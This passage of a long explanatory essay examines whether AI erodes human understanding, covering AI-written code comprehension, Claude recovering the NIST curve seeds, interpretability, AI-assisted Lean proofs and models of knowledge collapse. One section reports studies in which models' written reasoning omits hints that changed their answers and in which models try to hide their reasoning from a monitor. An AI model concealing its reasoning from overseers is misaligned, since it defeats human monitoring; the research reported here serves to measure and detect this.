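The chatbot saved people about ten minutes of programming, but they took half a minute longer to search for errors and missed a few more of them. That looks worthwhile for such small programs, and the gap between the first two rows was only just statistically significant. Memory also explained part of that gap. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, against 34% in the chatbot's, and that advantage would presumably fade within months. However, several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. One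 of them had stopped as soon as the tests passed, and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The agent users finished sooner and made fewer mistakes, but they scored much lower on surprise questions about what their code contained and what parts of it were for. There was no reliable difference on questions about how the page would behave if someone altered a piece of the code. This exception is important because people repairing a program need to make such predictions, whereas they can look up what the code contains.

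Next, everyone had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The former agent users did slightly better than the others, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Most of them still liked the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all." The students were working for course credit and would never need the game again, so they had little reason to study its code.

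Other small experiments had different results. Oertel and colleagues mention one with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between those who used AI and those who didn't. In an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, programmers took over code that other people had written with the help of AI and found it no harder to develop further than code written without it. Borg's result may be the most relevant to a company, because somebody other than the author eventually has to maintain most code.

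Overall, people seem to understand AI-written code somewhat less well than their own, at least on the day they make it. But the programs in these tests were tiny, and a participant who didn't understand one could read all of it in a few minutes, which a company can't do with six million lines.

### When AI does the repairs too

If an agent can repair code as well as write it, a company may not need anyone who can explain the code. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

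This is one success, chosen by the company that sells the product. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the sessions. At that rate of improvement, agents may soon handle most incidents faster than people could. Some developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that they fixed urgent faults faster in code they knew deeply. They were probably right, but they were comparing themselves with other people who didn't know the code.

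A company that relies on an agent for repairs needs the agent to work when the company's own systems don't. Usually it will, because a fault such as the wholesaler's missing invoices doesn't affect an AI service on the other side of the country. But if the fault cuts the company's network connection, or brings down a data centre that the AI service also uses, the company's staff will be worse off than AWS's engineers were in October 2025. Those engineers lost some of their tools for a while but still knew how the system worked.

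The people best placed to step in may also be getting less practice. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the AI tool GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Reviewing keeps them familiar with the project, so the loss is smaller than if they had stopped altogether. An Anthropic employee described a worse case, the days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

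### The case for not worrying

People who aren't worried can reply that this compares AI-written code with an ideal that few companies met. Programmers spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote, often somebody who has left. For that work, the fair comparison in Oertel and colleagues' experiment is between the chatbot's code and the unfamiliar code, and participants did much better with the chatbot's. They had at least asked for it, read some of it and watched it run. Humans wrote all the programs that paid out unemployment benefits in 2020, and many states still couldn't change them in time.

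It may also be a mistake to aim for line-by-line knowledge. Parnas wanted programmers to know less about one another's modules. A company could likewise let agents write any code behind an interface, provided that a written specification and good tests define what each module must do. If a module goes wrong, an agent can write a new one for a few dollars, and nobody has to understand the old one. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the related point that heavy use of AI need not lead to much comprehension debt if people test, question and explain what they accept. But a single obscure component can create a lot of debt if the rest of the system depends on it.

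This argument is mostly persuasive, and it suggests people should spend their limited attention on the places where modules meet. But the wholesaler had tests on both sides of such a place, and the tests missed the problem. Nobody could write a test for it without first noticing that the invoicing program relied on the order of the numbers. People usually notice such things because they understand how the system works.

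The volume of code is another difficulty. Humans have always produced code that nobody later understood, but only as fast as they could type. The company that He and colleagues studied had three times as many pull requests by April 2026 as in early 2025, but only one and a half times as many reviewers. Even if people understand each change as well as before, the amount of code that nobody understands will grow faster.

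### Is AI just another compiler?

In the 1950s, programmers wrote machine code by hand, and many doubted that a compiler could write it as well as they could. Compilers now produce nearly all machine code, hardly anybody reads it, and software still works. On this view, programmers who worry in 2026 about Python that nobody has read are repeating their predecessors' mistake.

The comparison fails because a compiler follows a fixed definition of the programming language, while an agent has to interpret an informal request. If the wholesaler's source code adds one to the last order number, the machine code from any correct compiler will do the same, so the programmer can tell what the program does from the source code alone. The request "Speed up order-taking" doesn't specify whether order numbers must stay in sequence, and two good agents could decide this differently while both following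 the request.

A fixed definition also makes mistakes easier to find. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described feeding random programs to several C compilers and comparing the results. Each program had only one correct result, so whenever two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong. The team found more than 325 previously unknown bugs this way. If someone gave the same request to several agents and compared their programs, many of the differences would exist only because the request was vague.

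Companies can delete the machine code a compiler produces and rebuild it from the source code, which people read and change. When an agent writes a program, they typically keep the program but lose the request, and repeating the request would probably produce a different program. The agent's output therefore becomes the source code, which people must be able to read to understand the system at all.

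An agent is more like a contractor who delivers a program and immediately leaves for good. Companies have bought software this way for decades, and some of that software still works.

Engineers could make the compiler comparison more accurate by writing a detailed specification, keeping it with the code and having agents work from it. They could then understand the system by reading the specification, much as they now read source code. They would still have to make decisions such as whether order numbers must stay in sequence and what happens to someone who falls ill on a public holiday. Decisions like these have always been a large part of programming.

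## Can AI preserve and restore understanding?

An engineer who inherits a program with no specification can ask an AI agent to work one out from the code. AI can also recover knowledge that people lost decades ago. In October 2026, a Claude model did this for a few numbers on which much of the internet's security depends.

### Where the curve seeds came from

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server proves its identity with a digital signature. Many signatures use an elliptic curve, such as one with the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b. The American standards agency NIST adopted several standard curves in 2000. Each curve's b came from a number called a seed, which a hash function scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could choose a seed to produce a particular b. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA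 curve origins* (2026).

Some people feared that the NSA knew of a rare weakness and had tried seed after seed until it found a curve with that weakness. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that they had some reason for this fear, since the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

Robinson (2026) recounts in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that two NSA engineers made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, but years later nobody could remember exactly how. The best story was that one of them, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, the cryptography engineer Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original phrases (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

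Nobody found them, because there were none. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude had the answer in under half an hour. It guessed that the NSA's program used a random number generator from an ordinary 1990s programming library.

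Such a generator holds a number, called its state, and updates it by a fixed rule, so its output isn't really random. Suppose the rule is to multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, the next states are 6, 1, 8 and 11. Each state can follow only one other, so somebody who sees the 11 can work back to the 7. The real generator has much larger states and outputs only part of each one. Claude therefore had to reconstruct the missing part with a standard mathematical technique, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026). It then ran the generator backwards. The starting states all end in the same 16 bits, so Claude could tell when it had gone back far enough. The rest of each starting state was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998.

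Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes checking this with his own program. For the curve P-256, he started the generator at 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to the early hours of 16 August 1997. He then took its output 20 bytes at a time, and the 1,842nd batch was the seed NIST had published.

This makes a backdoor very implausible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, it would have had only about a billion choices. The most worrying technique critics had proposed needed roughly a trillion times as many. The NSA's program also skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic knows why.

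The answer was unusually easy to check, since a wrong theory would have had almost no chance of reproducing even one of the seeds. It also shows a weakness in the obvious way of preserving know-how, interviewing experts before they retire, because anyone who had carefully written down the story about the joke would have preserved a mistake.

### Explaining old code

Old software is a more promising subject than old memories, because the program survives and people can run it. AI might have spared the states some of their trouble with COBOL in 2020. Fangjian Lei and colleagues (2025) used several AI agents together to explain 14 open-source COBOL projects, including files too long for the model to read at once. For about four-fifths of the projects, the explanations conveyed what the software was for and what it did.

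Colin Diggs and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, used AI to write comments for a health-records system in MUMPS, an old programming language, and for mainframe programs in assembly language. Human judges generally found the comments complete, useful and free of made-up information, though assembly language caused more difficulty. None of the automatic scores the researchers tried matched the judges' opinions well, so an agency that generates a million comments will still need people to read a sample.

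AI has been used to change old code as well as explain it. Celal Ziftci and colleagues at Google (2025) described 39 projects in which three developers updated existing code over twelve months, for instance by replacing 32-bit identification numbers with 64-bit ones. AI made about 69% of the 93,574 edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand, but this was self-reported, and Google has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI.

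These studies used models that are now old, and current ones are probably better. But a small open-source project is a much easier subject than a benefits system with forty years of amendments.

Some of what people want to know about a program is not in its code. Suppose a payroll program from 1984 deducts $2.50 a week from anyone whose record contains a 7 in a certain column. AI can find this rule in minutes and translate it into Java. The owners can check the translation by running both programs on ten years of past payrolls and comparing the results to the cent, much as AccComp's accountants used their old program to check their own work. But the 7 may stand for a union loan that members repaid long ago, or for a court order that is still in force, and the code would be the same in either case. If the firm kept its letters from 1984, AI could search them far faster than a clerk. Without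 such records it can only guess, which is dangerous because the next person to maintain the program may take a fluent guess for a fact.

### A machine that nobody designed in detail

People who rely on AI to explain their systems are also relying on a component that nobody fully understands. Engineers investigating the bug in AWS's Enactor could compare what the program did with what it was meant to do, because programmers had written each line for a purpose. Developers don't write a language model line by line in this way. They choose a general layout, which fixes the kinds of calculation the model can do, and fill it with billions of random numbers. They then give it text with the next word hidden. After each guess, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of words, the model can write essays and programs.

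The developers can follow the arithmetic from any input to its output, but they know little about why it works, because nobody chose the individual numbers or wrote down what any of them is for.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do after it has been trained. They can sometimes do this completely for very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into positions on circles and combined the angles. Large models are much harder to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024 Anthropic used a second network to separate the activity inside one of its models into millions of "features", many of which had a recognisable meaning. One responded to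 the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A year later Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how such features affect one another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence, because they predicted the effect of the change before making it. But the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of human work. In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on more limited problems where it could measure progress.

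AI can also help with this work. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2. To test each explanation, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict when the neuron would be active. Only a little over a thousand explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Most explanations were poor, but the researchers could tell that without understanding GPT-4.

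### Do a model's stated reasons match what it did?

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but its explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions, and had separately learned a way of adding that worked.

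Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should be more informative than an explanation given afterwards. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

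That result is less damning than it sounds, because a model can copy a hint without reasoning, so its written reasoning is less likely to mention the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave models harder tasks that they could not do without writing out the steps. The models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they had considerable help. Written reasoning therefore seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task.

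People are also unreliable at explaining their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nobody can read human experts' brains, so society relies mostly on checking their work. It can do the same with AI when there is something to check, as there was with the curve seeds. But if a bank asks its fraud model why it refused a payment, the answer is an account of the model's own processing, which is the kind of explanation people are least able to check.

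### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can check a great deal without understanding it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) lists three new results that mathematicians obtained with a great deal of help from AI, and orders them by how "digested" they were.

The first two proofs concern the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They show that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. The third proves the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. All three proofs are written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step.

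A successful check guarantees that the theorem, as typed into Lean, follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem someone meant to prove. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The November proof needs no outside force, which makes it a different theorem. The kernel accepts both proofs, so a person has to read the theorem statements to see which question each proof answers.

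The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked a proof of 17 million lines of code within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. So mathematicians can be about as sure of the Riemann hypothesis as they are of anything, and they need only understand one short statement and trust a few checking programs.

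They know much less about why it is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, was published two days after the proof. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. The guide is far from a full explanation, but it was produced quickly.

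People have made more progress in understanding the proofs about the fluid equations. The Euler proof is in a form that mathematicians can read. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs to be written up properly, but Tao says its strategy is broadly clear. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution must exist close to it. This was one of the approaches experts had expected to work.

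### What Thurston wanted from a proof

The American geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real product is human understanding of mathematics. He mentioned the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought people were unhappy with the proof less because they doubted it than because they wanted to know why the theorem was true.

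In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) apply this to OpenAI's proof from September. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. A very long logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, since nobody could write it without first having the ideas. AI can now produce "formal proofs that float free from any intelligible proof". De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI did not really solve the problem.

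That stretches the word "solve" too far. We now know that the equations can blow up under a smooth force. Knowing that something is true can also be useful by itself. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held. Programmers can now rely on that guarantee without reading Alpöge's proof. This is a safer kind of intellectual debt than using a drug without knowing how it works, because a theorem won't stop being true when conditions change.

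But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than an answer, particularly about fluids. On 3 September, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, since weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can do. Mathematicians valued it for the ideas they expected to find while solving it. He feared that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of such ideas.

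Something similar happened without AI in the 1970s, when Thurston proved a series of striking theorems in foliation theory, a branch of geometry, and other people began leaving the field within a couple of years. He came to think that he had given them answers when they wanted ways of thinking. In his next field he put more effort into teaching others the background, and they went on to prove many theorems of their own. Any solver who runs ahead of everyone else can therefore create this danger, though AI can do so in many more fields at once. Critics of Thurston's approach also complained that his incomplete proofs blocked other people's work, a problem that Lean would have solved.

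Thurston observed that mathematicians explain ideas to each other much better in conversation than on paper. In September Tristan Buckmaster explained to Tao by phone his earlier proof with Alpöge about fluids under an outside force. The proof adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies them until they take over just before the blow-up, when the next set of ripples follows. Tao could pass that idea on in a paragraph. He hopes Alpöge can help people in the same way with the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI system had found the proof by itself, people would have to ask the AI to explain it.

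### If the explainer stops too

While it was running, Forster's Machine could presumably have explained to Vashti how it worked, but she needed that explanation after it broke down. An explanation from AI protects people against such a failure only if they can check it, keep it and use it when the AI is no longer available.

If every AI system stopped tomorrow, the account of the curve seeds would easily survive. A starting time and a page of code fit on a sheet of paper, and any competent programmer could repeat the calculation on any computer. People can also store the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and check it again without AI. But they could not yet adapt the proof's methods to a new problem, because few people have worked through much of it.

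A firm can easily print out an explanation of an old payroll program, but its staff may not be able to use it. AccComp's program explained its calculations for years, and the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. A firm could test whether the printout is usable by giving it to an employee, switching off the AI for a day, and asking her to change one rule in the program.

Sometimes people have to act on what AI has found without seeing it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods affected or explain the attacks, and they urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. They had a good reason for secrecy, since an explanation would help attackers. They are moving their own systems by the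 middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. But engineers outside those companies and the government have to take their word for the weaknesses, much as engineers in 2000 took the NSA's word for the seeds.

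## Could a whole society's stock of knowledge shrink?

A society could lose knowledge if people stopped doing the work that renews it. Some economists call a lasting decline in a society's knowledge "knowledge collapse", and worry that AI could cause one. This differs from secrecy, where some people still have the knowledge. For example, somebody at Anthropic and OpenAI knows which cryptography is weak, even if outsiders don't.

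Suppose a programmer finds that a library crashes whenever a file name contains an apostrophe. In 2015 she would probably have asked about it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Someone would have explained the fault, and other people with the same problem could have found the explanation for years afterwards. In 2026 she asks an AI model, which fixes her program in a minute, and nobody else hears about it. She is better off, but strangers no longer benefit from her question. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. Nobody paid her for helping them, so she has no reason to keep posting her questions publicly.

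### Acemoglu's model

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has turned this idea into mathematics with two colleagues. In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, everyone has to get two things right. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases, which she shares with other doctors, and specific knowledge of her patient. Precise knowledge of the patient's symptoms is no help if nobody understands the disease. In the simplest version, her payoff is:

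payoff = (chance of being right about the disease × chance of being right about the patient) − cost of effort

A doctor's chance of being right about a disease depends on the stock of general knowledge she inherits, while being right about a particular patient depends on her own effort and the accuracy of any AI advice. Investigating the patient also adds slightly to the general stock, but later doctors get that benefit, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

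Good AI advice about the patient makes her own investigation less worthwhile, because each gain in accuracy matters less than the one before. A smaller stock of general knowledge also makes it less worthwhile, since a good diagnosis is of little use without a treatment. Once effort starts to fall, the decline can therefore feed itself. The stock changes from one generation to the next like this:

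1 / next stock = 1 / (stock + contribution) + change in the world

The stock measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, so 1 divided by the stock measures how uncertain that knowledge is. People's contributions reduce the uncertainty, and new diseases and drugs then increase it, even if nobody forgets anything.

### Two imaginary countries

Whether a society's stock of knowledge could shrink depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about 2%.

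In a hypothetical example, a diligent country has an elasticity of 2 and an easy-going one has an elasticity of 6. Both start with a stock of 1, and each generation contributes 1. This reduces uncertainty to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Changes in the world then add 0.5, returning it to 1, so the next generation also starts with a stock of 1. Without AI, both countries could maintain this stock indefinitely.

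Now AI reduces the reward for effort by 20%. Contributions fall to 0.8² = 0.64 in the diligent country and 0.8⁶ = 0.26 in the easy-going one. The diligent country's next stock is 1/(1/1.64 + 0.5) = 0.90, which reduces the reward a little more, and so on. The table uses the model's formula for how the reward depends on the stock, but for simplicity it ignores diminishing returns to a person's own effort. The numbers are invented.

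| Generations since AI arrived | Diligent country: stock | Diligent country: contribution | Easy-going country: stock | Easy-going country: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

The diligent country's stock of knowledge falls by about a fifth and then levels off, while the easy-going country's drifts towards zero. If people in the easy-going country gave up AI after five generations, the stock would slowly recover. After ten generations it would be too late, because so little general knowledge would remain that hardly anyone would find it worth adding to.

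In the full model, the outcome depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Below 4, the stock of knowledge settles at a positive level, which falls as the AI becomes more accurate and approaches zero as it becomes perfect. Above 4, the stock can get stuck at zero, and it always does if the AI is accurate enough. An elasticity above 4 would be very high. Economists' estimates of how much individuals change their working hours in response to pay are usually below 1, although it is much easier to stop posting answers on a website than to give up a job.

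Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run than either no AI or a nearly perfect one. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could deliberately make AI advice less accurate. Pooling knowledge among more people also helps, but, as with Henrich's toolmakers, the benefit grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of people.

### Would AI narrow what people know?

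Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models a different danger, in which people keep contributing but their contributions become more alike. The truth is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from the middle, leaving out more than two-fifths of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve that best fits the latest 100 samples. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes that curve to be all there is to know.

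After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they were half price. Without new generations, the narrowing stopped at the limits of the AI samples. It was also milder if people noticed quickly that full samples had become more valuable. For example, a historian who still visits archives is more likely to find something new when her colleagues have stopped going.

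In a small test, Peterson repeatedly asked two AI models to list twenty languages. They mentioned a sign language once and Italian hundreds of times, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. The comparison is a bit unfair because sign language users are spread across hundreds of languages.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested the worry on a much larger scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?* They asked 27 AI systems about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and counted how varied the claims were. Variety had generally increased over three years, contrary to the fear Peterson's model raises. But every system still produced less variety than the top 40 pages of a Google search, and large models produced less than small ones. The study measured what AI systems write, and nobody has shown that their users' beliefs have narrowed to match.

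The number of AI systems may also matter. In another model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*) find that separate AI systems help people learn when each pools knowledge from one place or subject, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but doubt that it will lead to collapse. Their most basic objection is that the model fixes the division between general and specific knowledge in advance. It therefore includes the knowledge people lose but leaves out new skills that AI may create, such as judging a machine's answers. They admit that nobody knows whether such skills would make up for the loss. They also object that AI can add to public knowledge.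 They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes any biologist can use. AI can also help people contribute more, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

Acemoglu and his colleagues had partly anticipated this. In one extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount to the stock in each generation, so the stock never reaches zero. In the easy-going country, for instance, it would settle at about 0.63 if AI added 0.2 per generation, a fifth of what people used to contribute. More accurate AI still makes the stock smaller in this extension, because people cut their effort while AI's contribution stays the same. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, AI's contribution grows as AI improves, so better AI can make the stock larger.

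Their assumption looks more realistic in 2026, when the same families of models answer everyday questions and prove famous theorems, but it suits some fields better than others. An AI system can try millions of proofs or programs and find out at once which ones work. It can't do the same with ways of calming a frightened patient, so it still depends on people to find out what works and tell others.

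People may also keep working for reasons the model leaves out. Doctors and lawyers need licences, fear lawsuits and care about their reputations, and universities pay people to produce public knowledge. Acemoglu and his colleagues agree that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. Workers who save time with AI may spend some of it on harder problems and publish what they find. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model disappears before the next one arrives, and argues that adding older people who teach the young would change the model's results about stability. These older people would surely slow a decline, but only if they had learned something themselves.

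Kallel and El Louadi also recall that Socrates warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and that later alarms about printing and the calculator proved largely false. They concede that AI differs from these technologies because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results. They think blurring AI advice is politically hopeless, since no company wants to make its product worse and no country wants to be the only one that insists on it.

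Nobody has measured the elasticity, which is the biggest gap. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting what their staff share publicly before and after. The study would have to distinguish people who share a bit less from people who stop, and run for years because habits and professional rules adjust slowly. It would still measure how contributions respond to AI, not how effort responds to its reward, which is what the threshold of 4 refers to.

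### What happened to Stack Overflow?

Stack Overflow has the most striking data. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The yearly number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Many newcomers found the site hostile. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, about half were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. The site also held some 24 million questions, so a programmer with an ordinary problem could often find that someone had already asked about it. These two factors had reduced the yearly number of questions by 39% from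 its peak over six years, but it then fell by 92% in three. AI is very likely the main cause of the later fall. The AI models had learned partly from Stack Overflow's own archive.

Other sites suggest caution. On a sister site for developers who use the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. However, *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) shows that experts had begun to leave earlier. Users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022. Cryptocurrency prices also crashed in 2022, which probably contributed to the site's decline.

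On Reddit, a general discussion site, the decline may not have happened. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities that give advice on matters such as law and money with 90 hobby communities. They estimate that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the others, and they can rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. When they ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found apparent effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to AI. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT arrived, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate. But the main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI and its answers were much worse.

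Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions about the Python language disappeared from Stack Overflow. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. The researchers conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and spares the more complex kind. This holds for the shares, but if Python questions declined in line with the rest of the site, the number of advanced questions also fell by more than 80%.

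Losing the basic questions need not reduce anyone's knowledge, since most of them probably repeated something in the archive. They may have mattered more as a way for newcomers to join the community. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that newer users were leaving while established contributors stayed. Some of those newcomers would presumably have become the next contributors.

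It is also unclear how much knowledge has been lost and how much has only moved. Programmers may be discussing the same problems in private chats with AI or on their employers' internal pages. If an AI company trains its next model on those chats, their contents survive in some form, but outsiders can no longer read or correct them. That is a loss for the rest of society, even if the company knows more than ever.

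Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model, unlike a more optimistic theory, predicts that AI's answers should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. In programming, AI has so far improved enormously even as people left Stack Overflow. This is fairly good evidence against collapse in programming, but AI can test its own answers there. Medicine or local building regulations would be a harder test.

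### Will there be enough new experts?

Knowledge also depends on young people learning a profession, which they do mostly in junior jobs. Acemoglu and his colleagues mention a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks, so experts stop passing on tacit knowledge to novices. Each firm saves money, but all firms later have fewer experts to hire, which is similar to what Blow feared with game engines.

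In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for signs of this in American payroll records. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs were not affected. The comparison allowed for firm-wide shocks, such as a fall in sales. But interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic may well have stopped recruiting juniors first. The fall also began when AI could do very little of a programmer's job. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, although their data covered only the chatbots'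 first two years.

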